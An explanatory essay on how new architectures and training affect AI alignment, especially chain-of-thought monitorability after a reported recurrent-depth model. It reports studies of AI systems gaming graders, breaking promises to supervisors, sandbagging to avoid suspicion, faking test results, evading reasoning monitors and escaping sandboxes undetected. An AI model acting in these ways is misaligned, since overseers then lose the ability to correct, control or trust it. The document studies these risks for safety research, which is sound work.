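Audits before release rely on a model's weights staying fixed afterward. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so. Methods from the game later informed audits of production models. But if a model kept learning while people used it, the version a customer talked to in June might differ from the one auditors had examined in March. Byrnes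 expects future AI to learn on its own in this open-ended way, and considers this a severe alignment problem.

### What counts as a language model

Authors disagree about which of these assumptions a system must satisfy to count as a language model. Kenton and colleagues define "language agents" by their output alone, so the term includes a system that learned to play a text adventure only by reinforcement learning and was never trained on text people wrote for other purposes.

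Hubinger and colleagues treat prediction as the defining feature of a language model. They compare collecting training data to pointing a camera at the world. A model that predicts images and video as well as text has more cameras, so they call it a language model too. They are less sure about heavily fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning might turn a predictor into something else, and none of their safety methods would then apply, even if the network kept the same structure and still produced text.

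A writer on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, proposed a broader definition in early 2026. It covers any AI that developers pretrain on a large amount of data about the world, including language, and then fine-tune or train by reinforcement learning, using gradient descent throughout. The AI need not be a transformer and its data need not be mainly text, so a robot controller trained mostly on video, with a network design that nobody has invented yet, could qualify. The definition would exclude the system that plays text adventures, as well as a chatbot that gained most of its abilities after training by adding to a memory bank.

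Two people can therefore agree that powerful AI will be "an LLM" while expecting quite different systems. The prediction is much more likely to be true under the broad definition, but that doesn't help somebody who studies induction heads, because many of the extra systems the definition covers might not have any.

### Why language models might be easy to align

Some people would be glad to see the bet succeed. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that we got lucky with language models because they learn to speak and learn what people value long before they are capable enough to take over. Developers can reward examples of good behaviour instead of formally defining it, and the network will usually pick up the general idea. They can also ask a model during training whether the process is giving it bad drives.

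Hubinger and colleagues give a more technical reason. Training can produce a model that pursues something other than its training objective, if the two coincide on the training data. Preventing this is called inner alignment. They consider getting a model to predict data the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is so simple.

The suggestion about talking to the model is weak because, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, asking a system what it is trying to do isn't enough when nobody would know whether to trust the answer. The argument from human concepts also has a gap. A model could understand human values very well and still not act on them, just as a con artist understands honesty but deceives people.

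Byrnes has an explanation for why language models mostly do act on them. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. This turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour, along with the habits and desires behind it. People learn differently, because they imitate when they want to. Somebody may take up skateboarding because a person they admire has started, but become less likely to if a person they despise has. A pretrained model's imitation doesn't depend on any such desire. And since people who are being kind are rarely carrying out the first step of a ruthless plan, a model that copies them probably isn't either.

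Byrnes estimates that when a language model does something impressive, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with a somewhat made-up example, a prompt that asks for a difficult proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Counting how many times each stage doubles the probability gives

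- pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156
- RLHF: log₂(10⁻² / 10⁻³) ≈ 3.3
- reinforcement learning on checkable tasks: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻²) ≈ 4.9

Pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings, which is close to the guess of 99%. However, counting doublings may understate the importance of reinforcement learning. An untrained network produces gibberish, so many of the 156 doublings are needed just to get it to write coherent mathematics. Fewer than five doublings can take a behavior such as cheating from 1% of a model's answers to 30%.

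### What reinforcement learning does to the protection

Byrnes thinks the protection is already weakening. Suppose that after pretraining, 57% of a model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, 3% is nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 40% is rude or incoherent. RLHF removes the 40%. The people comparing answers can't tell the two sorts of niceness apart, so their ratio stays at 19 to 1, and they now make up 95% and 5% of the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects the treacherous share to grow. The percentages are invented, but he draws the same pattern.

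In mid-2025, his evidence was partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than the previous generation. That September, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in several of the most advanced models. Scheming means that a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other agenda. OpenAI had designed the tests with Apollo Research, which looks for hidden misalignment in AI systems. The results were worrying, but they didn't show that reinforcement learning had caused the behaviour.

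*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to showing that because it follows one model through its training. It examines whether a model learns to aim at satisfying its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to measure because a model that aims to satisfy its users behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy its grader whenever the same output would do both.

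The team took checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, from a run of reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. They then trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred some feature f and the developer preferred its opposite. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. The measure is how much more often f appears when the grader is the one that likes it:

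grader gap = rate(f | grader likes f, developer likes not-f) − rate(f | grader likes not-f, developer likes f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For trivial features such as the style of quotation marks in code, the average gap trended upwards over the run. The equivalent gap between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

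Højmark and colleagues also ran a less trivial test, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

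The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the 9% figure is more informative. The model could keep its promise, and mostly did when it believed honesty would score well. None of these checkpoints had gone through safety training, so we can't infer from this result how the released version of o3 behaved.

The method seems to measure what it is supposed to. When the team applied it to an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Other companies have seen related behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.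 A version of Claude Mythos once got unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under selection. In its simplest form,

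Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is how much training favours that answer, and the bars mark averages. The trait spreads when it correlates with what training favours. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers cut corners, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training reweights answers in proportion to their success, corner-cutting rises to 27% after one round and 36% after two. In tests on language models, estimates from the equation closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

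The variety of the training may matter as well as the amount. A trick that exploits a flaw in the scoring program on one task may be useless on the next, but working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more diversity is needed, roughly according to a power law. Real training runs may not follow this pattern as neatly.

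Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the normal score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, lists things current models routinely do to score well, including writing the expected test results into their code and playing down problems. It also calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", which is somewhat reassuring for now.

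### How much of the protection survives

The evidence from o3 may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 had probably been through much less reinforcement learning than o3. The two results can both be right if reward-seeking appears only after enough of this training.

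A more general defence is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do, so a good pretrained model should still lead to a good final one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support for this from short training runs on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose a lot under strict marking, which depends on how the model presents its answer, but only modestly under lenient marking. The features that grew inside the network were mostly ones that respond to paragraph breaks, new lines and the divisions between steps. The models had mainly learned to set out their answers so that a program could find them. But the leading companies' training runs are longer, so the finding may not apply to their models.

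The starting point matters in longer runs too, at least in theory. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, shows how the strategies a model happens to try early can get reinforced and crowd out the rest. Geodesic therefore focuses on a model's alignment just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Intervening then makes sense if the language-model bet is right, though it requires a stage of training before reinforcement learning.

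Developers can also try to make good traits spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations in fields such as health and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They wanted to see whether the benefits would persist and extend to situations outside the training. The Price equation applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so this could work if honest answers also tend to score well. Byrnes thinks developers can lose less niceness for each gain in competence, for instance by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate the loss.

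The selection argument is weakest where a model has to learn something people never demonstrated. Koller found that written reasoning drifts from normal language specifically on new kinds of task, where developers can't draw the desired behaviour out of the pretrained model. That study is about language and not motives, but the same may well be true of motives, since imitation can't guide a model through work nobody has done. Transformative AI would presumably do a lot of such work, so it could satisfy all six assumptions and still get rather little protection from having once learned to imitate people.

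## Which technical changes would break which bet

The many proposed successors to today's language models range from a more efficient attention layer to an artificial brain. Few would break all six assumptions in the language-model bet: a transformer, text produced one token at a time, training on human data before reinforcement learning, the character of an assistant, readable reasoning and fixed weights. The prosaic bet is harder to break because it fails only if powerful AI needs a new idea about intelligence.

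### Changes that leave a language model in place

Several open models already contain the smallest change. With full attention, a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons between tokens. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead. For each token t, the network computes a key kₜ, which works like a label, and a value vₜ, which holds the content. It adds the pair to a table of numbers S and looks things up in that table with a query qₜ:

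Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Linear attention stores information about the text in a table of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the entries become harder to tell apart as the text gets longer. Developers therefore mix linear-attention layers with full-attention layers. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three layers of a refined linear attention for every layer of full attention, and MiniMax-M1 had seven linear-attention layers for every full one. MiniMax went back to full attention for its next model, so the reduction in computation evidently isn't always worth the loss of precision.

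A hybrid model that keeps only some full-attention layers weakens the assumption that the model is a transformer, but doesn't quite break it. Anyone tracing induction heads would have to check whether the remaining full-attention layers still contain them.

Diffusion changes the order in which a model produces text. A diffusion language model such as LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. In each round it predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions to which it gives the highest probability, and blanks out the rest again. An answer of 256 tokens might take 32 rounds, with eight tokens settled in each. The model is still a transformer trained on human text and then trained to chat, so the only assumption that fails outright is that it writes its answer in order. But the model can settle its conclusion in an early round and fill in the argument above it later, so a reader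 can't assume that the steps on the page came before the answer.

A model with recurrent depth still writes ordinary text, but it runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between one token and the next. This threatens the assumption that the model's reasoning is readable. The size of the threat depends on how many times the layers are repeated.

A model that keeps learning after release would no longer have fixed weights. Chatbots today usually remember last week's work because the harness saved notes and put them back into the input. A system that kept learning might instead run gradient descent on each day's transcripts. Titans, a Google research design from the end of 2024, has a memory module that adjusts its own weights as it reads, with larger adjustments for more surprising text.

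If a model keeps learning after deployment, its weights are no longer fixed, which puts other assumptions of the language-model bet at risk. Developers train the assistant's character once, but interactions with users would keep changing the weights, so the character may drift. And if most of the system's ability eventually comes from what it learned after deployment, its origin in human data will explain much less about how it behaves. The prosaic bet holds as long as known methods are enough to build such a system. They might not be, because networks that learn new material tend to lose some of the old, and nobody has fully solved that problem.

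### Systems that start somewhere else

The language-model bet would fail if an agent learned by trial and error first and found out about the human world afterwards. It would start with random weights in a simulated environment, receive rewards for reaching goals, and perhaps pick up language later as another tool. DeepMind's XLand project trained agents from scratch in 2021 on hundreds of thousands of simulated games. Such an agent might end up as a transformer that chats fluently, and a user might not notice any difference. But its drives would come from the rewards, with no earlier stage in which it absorbed human habits. The prosaic bet would do very well in this case, and Christiano's 2016 sketch resembles this agent more than it resembles ChatGPT.

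Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and wants systems that learn how the physical world works. In his design, an encoder E turns a stretch of video x into a list of numbers, and does the same for the stretch y that follows. A predictor P then has to guess the second list from the first and from the action a that someone took in between. Training reduces

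‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Individual pixels don't appear in this loss, so the network can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. The network could also make the loss zero by encoding every video as the same list, so designers need a mechanism to prevent that. To act, the system tests sequences of actions in its predictor and chooses the one whose predicted outcome scores best on criteria its designers specified.

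Meta built V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system of this kind, from transformers and trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. If powerful AI were built this way, it would still use transformers, as today's AI does, but alignment researchers would lose nearly everything they rely on in a chatbot, because there would be no assistant to question and no written reasoning to read. The prosaic bet would still hold, since gradient descent, prediction and planning are all familiar, as is the difficulty of specifying the right cost functions.

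The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which work on explicit facts and rules. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is an example. Its symbolic engine derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the engine tries again.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and their effect on the two bets depends on which part does most of the reasoning. Marcus has argued that language models that write and run code are already a step in this direction, and if they count, both bets survive. He also wants systems to keep an explicit model of the world and reason over it. A system that mainly did that would break the language-model bet, although people could probably read its reasoning more reliably than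 they can read a chain of thought. The effect on the prosaic bet is unclear. Hand-written rules are an old method but hardly machine learning, and a system that learned its own rules across every subject might require a new idea.

Byrnes's brain-like AGI is the largest change. He divides the brain into a learning system, which is mostly cortex, and a much smaller steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system starts knowing almost nothing, builds a model of the world, makes plans and keeps learning for life. The steering system supplies innate rewards and punishments, such as those for eating and pain, and it also makes people care what others think of them. An AI built this way would propose plans, estimate how rewarding each would be and pursue the best. Byrnes thinks nobody has yet discovered the learning algorithm it would need.

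### What each change breaks

The prosaic bet has two columns here because Christiano's definition and that of Shah and colleagues come apart in the last two rows.

| Change | Assumptions that fail | Language-model bet | Prosaic bet, Christiano's definition | Prosaic bet, learning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid attention | Transformer, in part | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Text diffusion | One token at a time | Mostly survives | Survives | Survives |
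| Recurrent depth | Readable reasoning, more so with more passes | Mostly survives if there are few passes | Survives | Survives |
| Learning after release | Fixed weights; perhaps the assistant character later | Weakened | Survives if known methods are enough | Survives |
| Reinforcement learning first | Human data first; probably the assistant character and readable reasoning | Fails | Survives | Survives |
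| World models without language | One token at a time, assistant character, readable reasoning; human data in part | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Networks with symbolic rules | Depends on how much the rules do | Survives for a chatbot with tools, fails for a system centred on rules | Unclear | Survives if the system learns most of what it knows |
| Brain-like AGI | All six | Fails | Fails | Probably survives |

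Brain-like AGI fails Christiano's test because it depends on a learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet. It would probably pass Shah and colleagues' test, because it would get its abilities by learning a great deal and searching over plans. Someone would have to design its fixed innate rewards, but AlphaZero also has fixed rules and still passes.

Shah and colleagues also say that scaling up computation and data is important, but Byrnes suspects that brain-like AGI would need far less computing power than current models do. If a small team could train it on modest hardware, it might fit the words "learning and search" while undermining most of the evidence for the current paradigm, which concerns money, chips and ever larger training runs. So even if the prosaic bet "survives" brain-like AGI, some work based on it would not. Research on badly specified rewards might well still apply,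 but a plan that relies on only a few companies being able to afford the largest training runs would fail.

### How recurrent depth works

The largest changes in the table are still hypothetical, but recurrent depth may already be in a leading product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The debate about it shows that a fairly small change can matter to one branch of alignment research and hardly at all to others.

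An ordinary transformer passes each token up through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights, and predicts the next token at the top. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, works like this:

1. The network turns the token into a list of numbers, h₀.
2. The stack of blocks, F, processes the list, so h₁ = F(h₀).
3. The result goes back to the bottom of the same stack, with the same weights, so h₂ = F(h₁), and so on for R passes.
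4. Only the final list, h_R, goes to the output layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 blocks. Each token goes through them twice, for 44 block applications. The model stores only 22 blocks of weights but needs about as much computation as a 44-block model. Its developers found that a third pass helped a little but wasn't worth the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro has 48 blocks and uses four passes, for 192 applications. A 2025 research model has two blocks at the start, four that repeat and two at the end, and whoever runs it can choose the number of repeats. With 32 repeats, each token gets 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 applications.

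In experiments that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a network could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. A September 2026 study compared looped and conventional networks at the same computation per token and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same loss, a decent saving for a company that spends billions on training. Looping would not break the prosaic bet, because the basic idea dates from 2018.

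To see the effect on written reasoning, suppose a problem takes N steps that the network must do one after another, and the network can do at most D of them before it has to produce a token. To get further, it has to write something down and read it back in. It therefore needs at least roughly

N / D

tokens of written working. A problem with 10,000 steps needs 100 tokens if D is 100, and 50 if D is 200. It needs almost none if D is 10,000. The numbers are invented and real networks don't use their depth this efficiently, but they show why the number of passes matters so much. Doubling the depth leaves most of a long argument on the page, while multiplying it by a hundred might leave nothing.

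Some designs would remove the limit. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, passes the network's final internal state for one token into its calculation for the next. Information could then build up over thousands of tokens without appearing in the text. Researchers use the term "neuralese" for model reasoning that people can't read, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* With a one-billion-parameter base model, the full-bandwidth design produced shorter written reasoning on a mathematics test, but according to Raschka the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

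### The case for reading a model's reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly called for protecting AI models' written reasoning. They argued that it gives people an unusual opportunity to see what an AI agent intends. If a monitor flags something suspicious, someone can investigate or stop the agent.

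They had two reasons to expect this to work. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because the text is its working memory, and models often do so even when they don't have to. The first reason is much stronger because it follows from how the network operates, while the second is a habit that can change with the next round of training.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. More reinforcement learning could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary language, developers might train it to look good, and new architectures might let models reason without writing it out. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing. They also wanted companies to publish measurements of monitorability.

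In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. This is encouraging, because a model that can't control what its reasoning looks like on request probably can't disguise it well either. But experts disagree about how long written reasoning will last. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 of them in May for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one of their main disagreements was whether internal reasoning would replace it.

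### What The Information reported and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra came out, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The technique was recurrent depth, which Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI had used for only part of the network.

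OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of its current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra has loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same statement. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but points out that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't calculate the number of passes from the ratio.

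OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with previous models. It discusses architecture only in relation to controllability, the model's ability to write its reasoning as instructed. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for the increase in controllability, but it gives no such assurance about how much Astra can work out without writing anything, which is the ability that recurrent depth ought to increase.

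### The alarmed reading and the calmer one

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". People who took this view worried less about Astra's depth than about the precedent. If one company gains from a few extra passes, its competitors have a reason to use more. Hashim reports that some saw any step that might weaken monitoring as "crossing the Rubicon", because they wanted a norm that companies never trade monitorability for performance.

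The larger concern in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* is OpenAI's reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring. According to the post, Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) makes this method the company's primary bet. The post also quotes him as saying in the essay that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this sort of change, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

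Raschka is much less worried. He expects a more capable model to write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than its larger sibling GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and nobody seems to conclude that Sol is much harder to understand. He also points out that written reasoning was never guaranteed to describe everything that happens inside a model. He would be more concerned if looped models produced misleading reasoning more often than ordinary ones, but he knows of no strong evidence that they do.

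Tomek Korbak, a joint first author of the 2025 paper who was at OpenAI when Astra came out, also played down the role of architecture. According to Gizmodo, he thinks monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent. Pachocki had also said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

This may well mean that recurrent depth is not the main cause of reasoning becoming harder to read, but that isn't very reassuring. A company could stop using loops if they were the cause, but if the cause is ordinary progress, avoiding one design won't be enough to keep its models' reasoning readable. Raschka's comparison with Luna and Sol is also weaker than it first seems. A student who needs no scrap paper has probably understood the subject, but leaves an examiner with less evidence of whether they cheated.

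### What the measurements show

AISI measured Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems solved without any written working. This is how long a strong human competitor takes on problems that the model gets right about half the time. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, nearly nine times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A later account of AISI's work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about six.

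This result makes Pachocki's figure less reassuring. The depth of OpenAI's models is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the unwritten time horizon grew several-fold from one model to the next. The horizon is measured in minutes of human effort rather than steps of computation, so it needn't rise with depth. Still, a model can evidently learn to do much more with about the same depth, so limiting depth only loosely limits what it can do unobserved.

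Controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, also rose. The tests ask a model to solve a problem while, for example, reasoning only in lower-case letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied only 1.7% of the time, while Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. On AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. OpenAI had found low controllability reassuring in March. By September most of that reassurance was gone, though long stretches of reasoning remained harder to control.

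AISI found that people could still generally understand the raw reasoning Astra does write out, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models and included more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the text got less legible late in long tasks.

OpenAI measured monitorability directly by giving a second model different parts of the record and having it answer questions about what Astra had done. When this monitor could read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap came from short or empty reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. In a couple of the test environments, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. For example, Astra might have changed its answer because of a hint but written its reasoning as if it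 had reached the answer independently.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did somewhat better than they had with Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly carry out a harmful side task, Astra got past reasoning-only monitors more often than Sol did, but monitors with access to its actions caught much more.

The most encouraging result concerns problems that Astra can't solve without writing. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that normally take between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with the full record always noticed. This fits the first reason Korbak and colleagues gave, that a model that needs the text as working memory can't easily keep its work out of the text. But the set of problems for which it needs the text is shrinking. OpenAI says Astra has less need to write out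 its reasoning and less of a tendency to do so, and the 2025 paper relied on both the need and the tendency.

### What is making reasoning harder to read

Architecture is one of several causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from November, found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without written steps. So does better pretraining, which the study measures by perplexity:

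perplexity = e^L

where L is the average pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity can do more without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can add to the effect. This fits OpenAI's statements about Astra quite well. The company could be right that architecture didn't raise controllability, and recurrent depth could still have contributed to the longer unwritten time horizon. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, because that would take two models with the same training, one with loops and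 one without.

The link with perplexity is more troubling for the language-model bet than the report about Astra was. Developers have lowered perplexity in every generation of models, and doing so is the purpose of pretraining. The assumption that reasoning is readable could therefore fail gradually in a conventional transformer, with no change in architecture for observers to notice.

Other companies' models show some of the same changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Watching a model's actions isn't a complete substitute for reading its reasoning. In one simulation, a monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. When a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with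 its safeguards off, tried to get out of the least secure sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model goes on to do. Writing C for the reasoning and Y for the output, the quantity they want to increase is the mutual information

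I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains of it after reading the reasoning. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, there is one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that settles the question carries one bit of information, and reasoning that would look the same either way carries none. The method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. It doesn't require the developer to train against a monitor, which might teach a model to look innocent. Nobody has shown yet that it works on a model as capable as Astra, and it can't bring back the need to write things down.

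OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside training. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI hasn't said what the limit is.

### Whether it is still a language model

Astra is still a language model by any ordinary definition, with or without loops, but that doesn't settle how much had changed for alignment research by September. Little had changed for work on its character or on audits before release, but projects that depended on reading the reasoning had lost part of what they relied on.

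It is just as easy to overestimate the effect of a technical change. If a diffusion model or a hybrid replaced transformer language models next year, someone who studies how assistants respond to dangerous requests could probably carry on as before. It is more useful to ask which of the six assumptions a project needs and whether the new system still satisfies them. The answer can be a matter of degree. For example, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning still catches a good deal when the task is long and difficult, but much less when the task is short.

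## How much alignment research survives a change of system

Alignment research has already been through one large change of system. In 2017, researchers who ran experiments mostly used agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. By 2022, most had moved to language models. The two kinds of system have little in common beyond neural networks and gradient descent, so what happened to the older work is probably the best evidence of how well methods and findings transfer from one kind of system to another.

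### RLHF, from Atari to GPT-3

RLHF made the move from agents to chatbots most successfully. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a score. Their method had the same parts as the RLHF used on chatbots, but people chose between one-to-two-second video clips of the agent, which kept acting and learning while they chose.

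The reward model gives every moment in a clip a number. If the numbers for the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

About 73% of the time, people should therefore prefer a clip whose total reward is one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

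With 700 comparisons and no access to the real score, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the agents improved on most of them but couldn't beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, though it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip.

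*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that games were convenient because they have a real score, which researchers could hide from the agent and then use to check the method. In that follow-up, the agent first imitated expert players, then learned from comparisons. Developers now train chatbots in much the same order.

Three of the six researchers on the 2017 paper also helped extend the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People now picked the best of four pieces of text. The reward model started from the language model's weights, since scoring text required an understanding of language.

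The model in training also started out pretrained, and this created a problem that the Atari agents didn't have. Reinforcement learning could push the model so far towards high scores that it stopped writing sensible English. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty, an idea they took from earlier work on generating music and dialogue. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it, the reward becomes

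r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 20 times more likely loses about 3β.

After training on only 5,000 human comparisons to continue text in a particular style, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarisation models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

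The method's failures carried over too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on forever. Ziegler and colleagues found that the timing of feedback still mattered. For one set of summaries, labellers preferred the model that had received comparisons throughout training over one that had received them only at the start, 71% of the time. Timing made no such difference on the simpler style tasks.

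*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) credits the 2017 method and applies it to GPT-3. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 85% of the time. The network, the tasks and the reinforcement learning algorithm had all changed since 2017, but people still compared outputs, and a reward model still learned from their choices.

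### Debate and circuits

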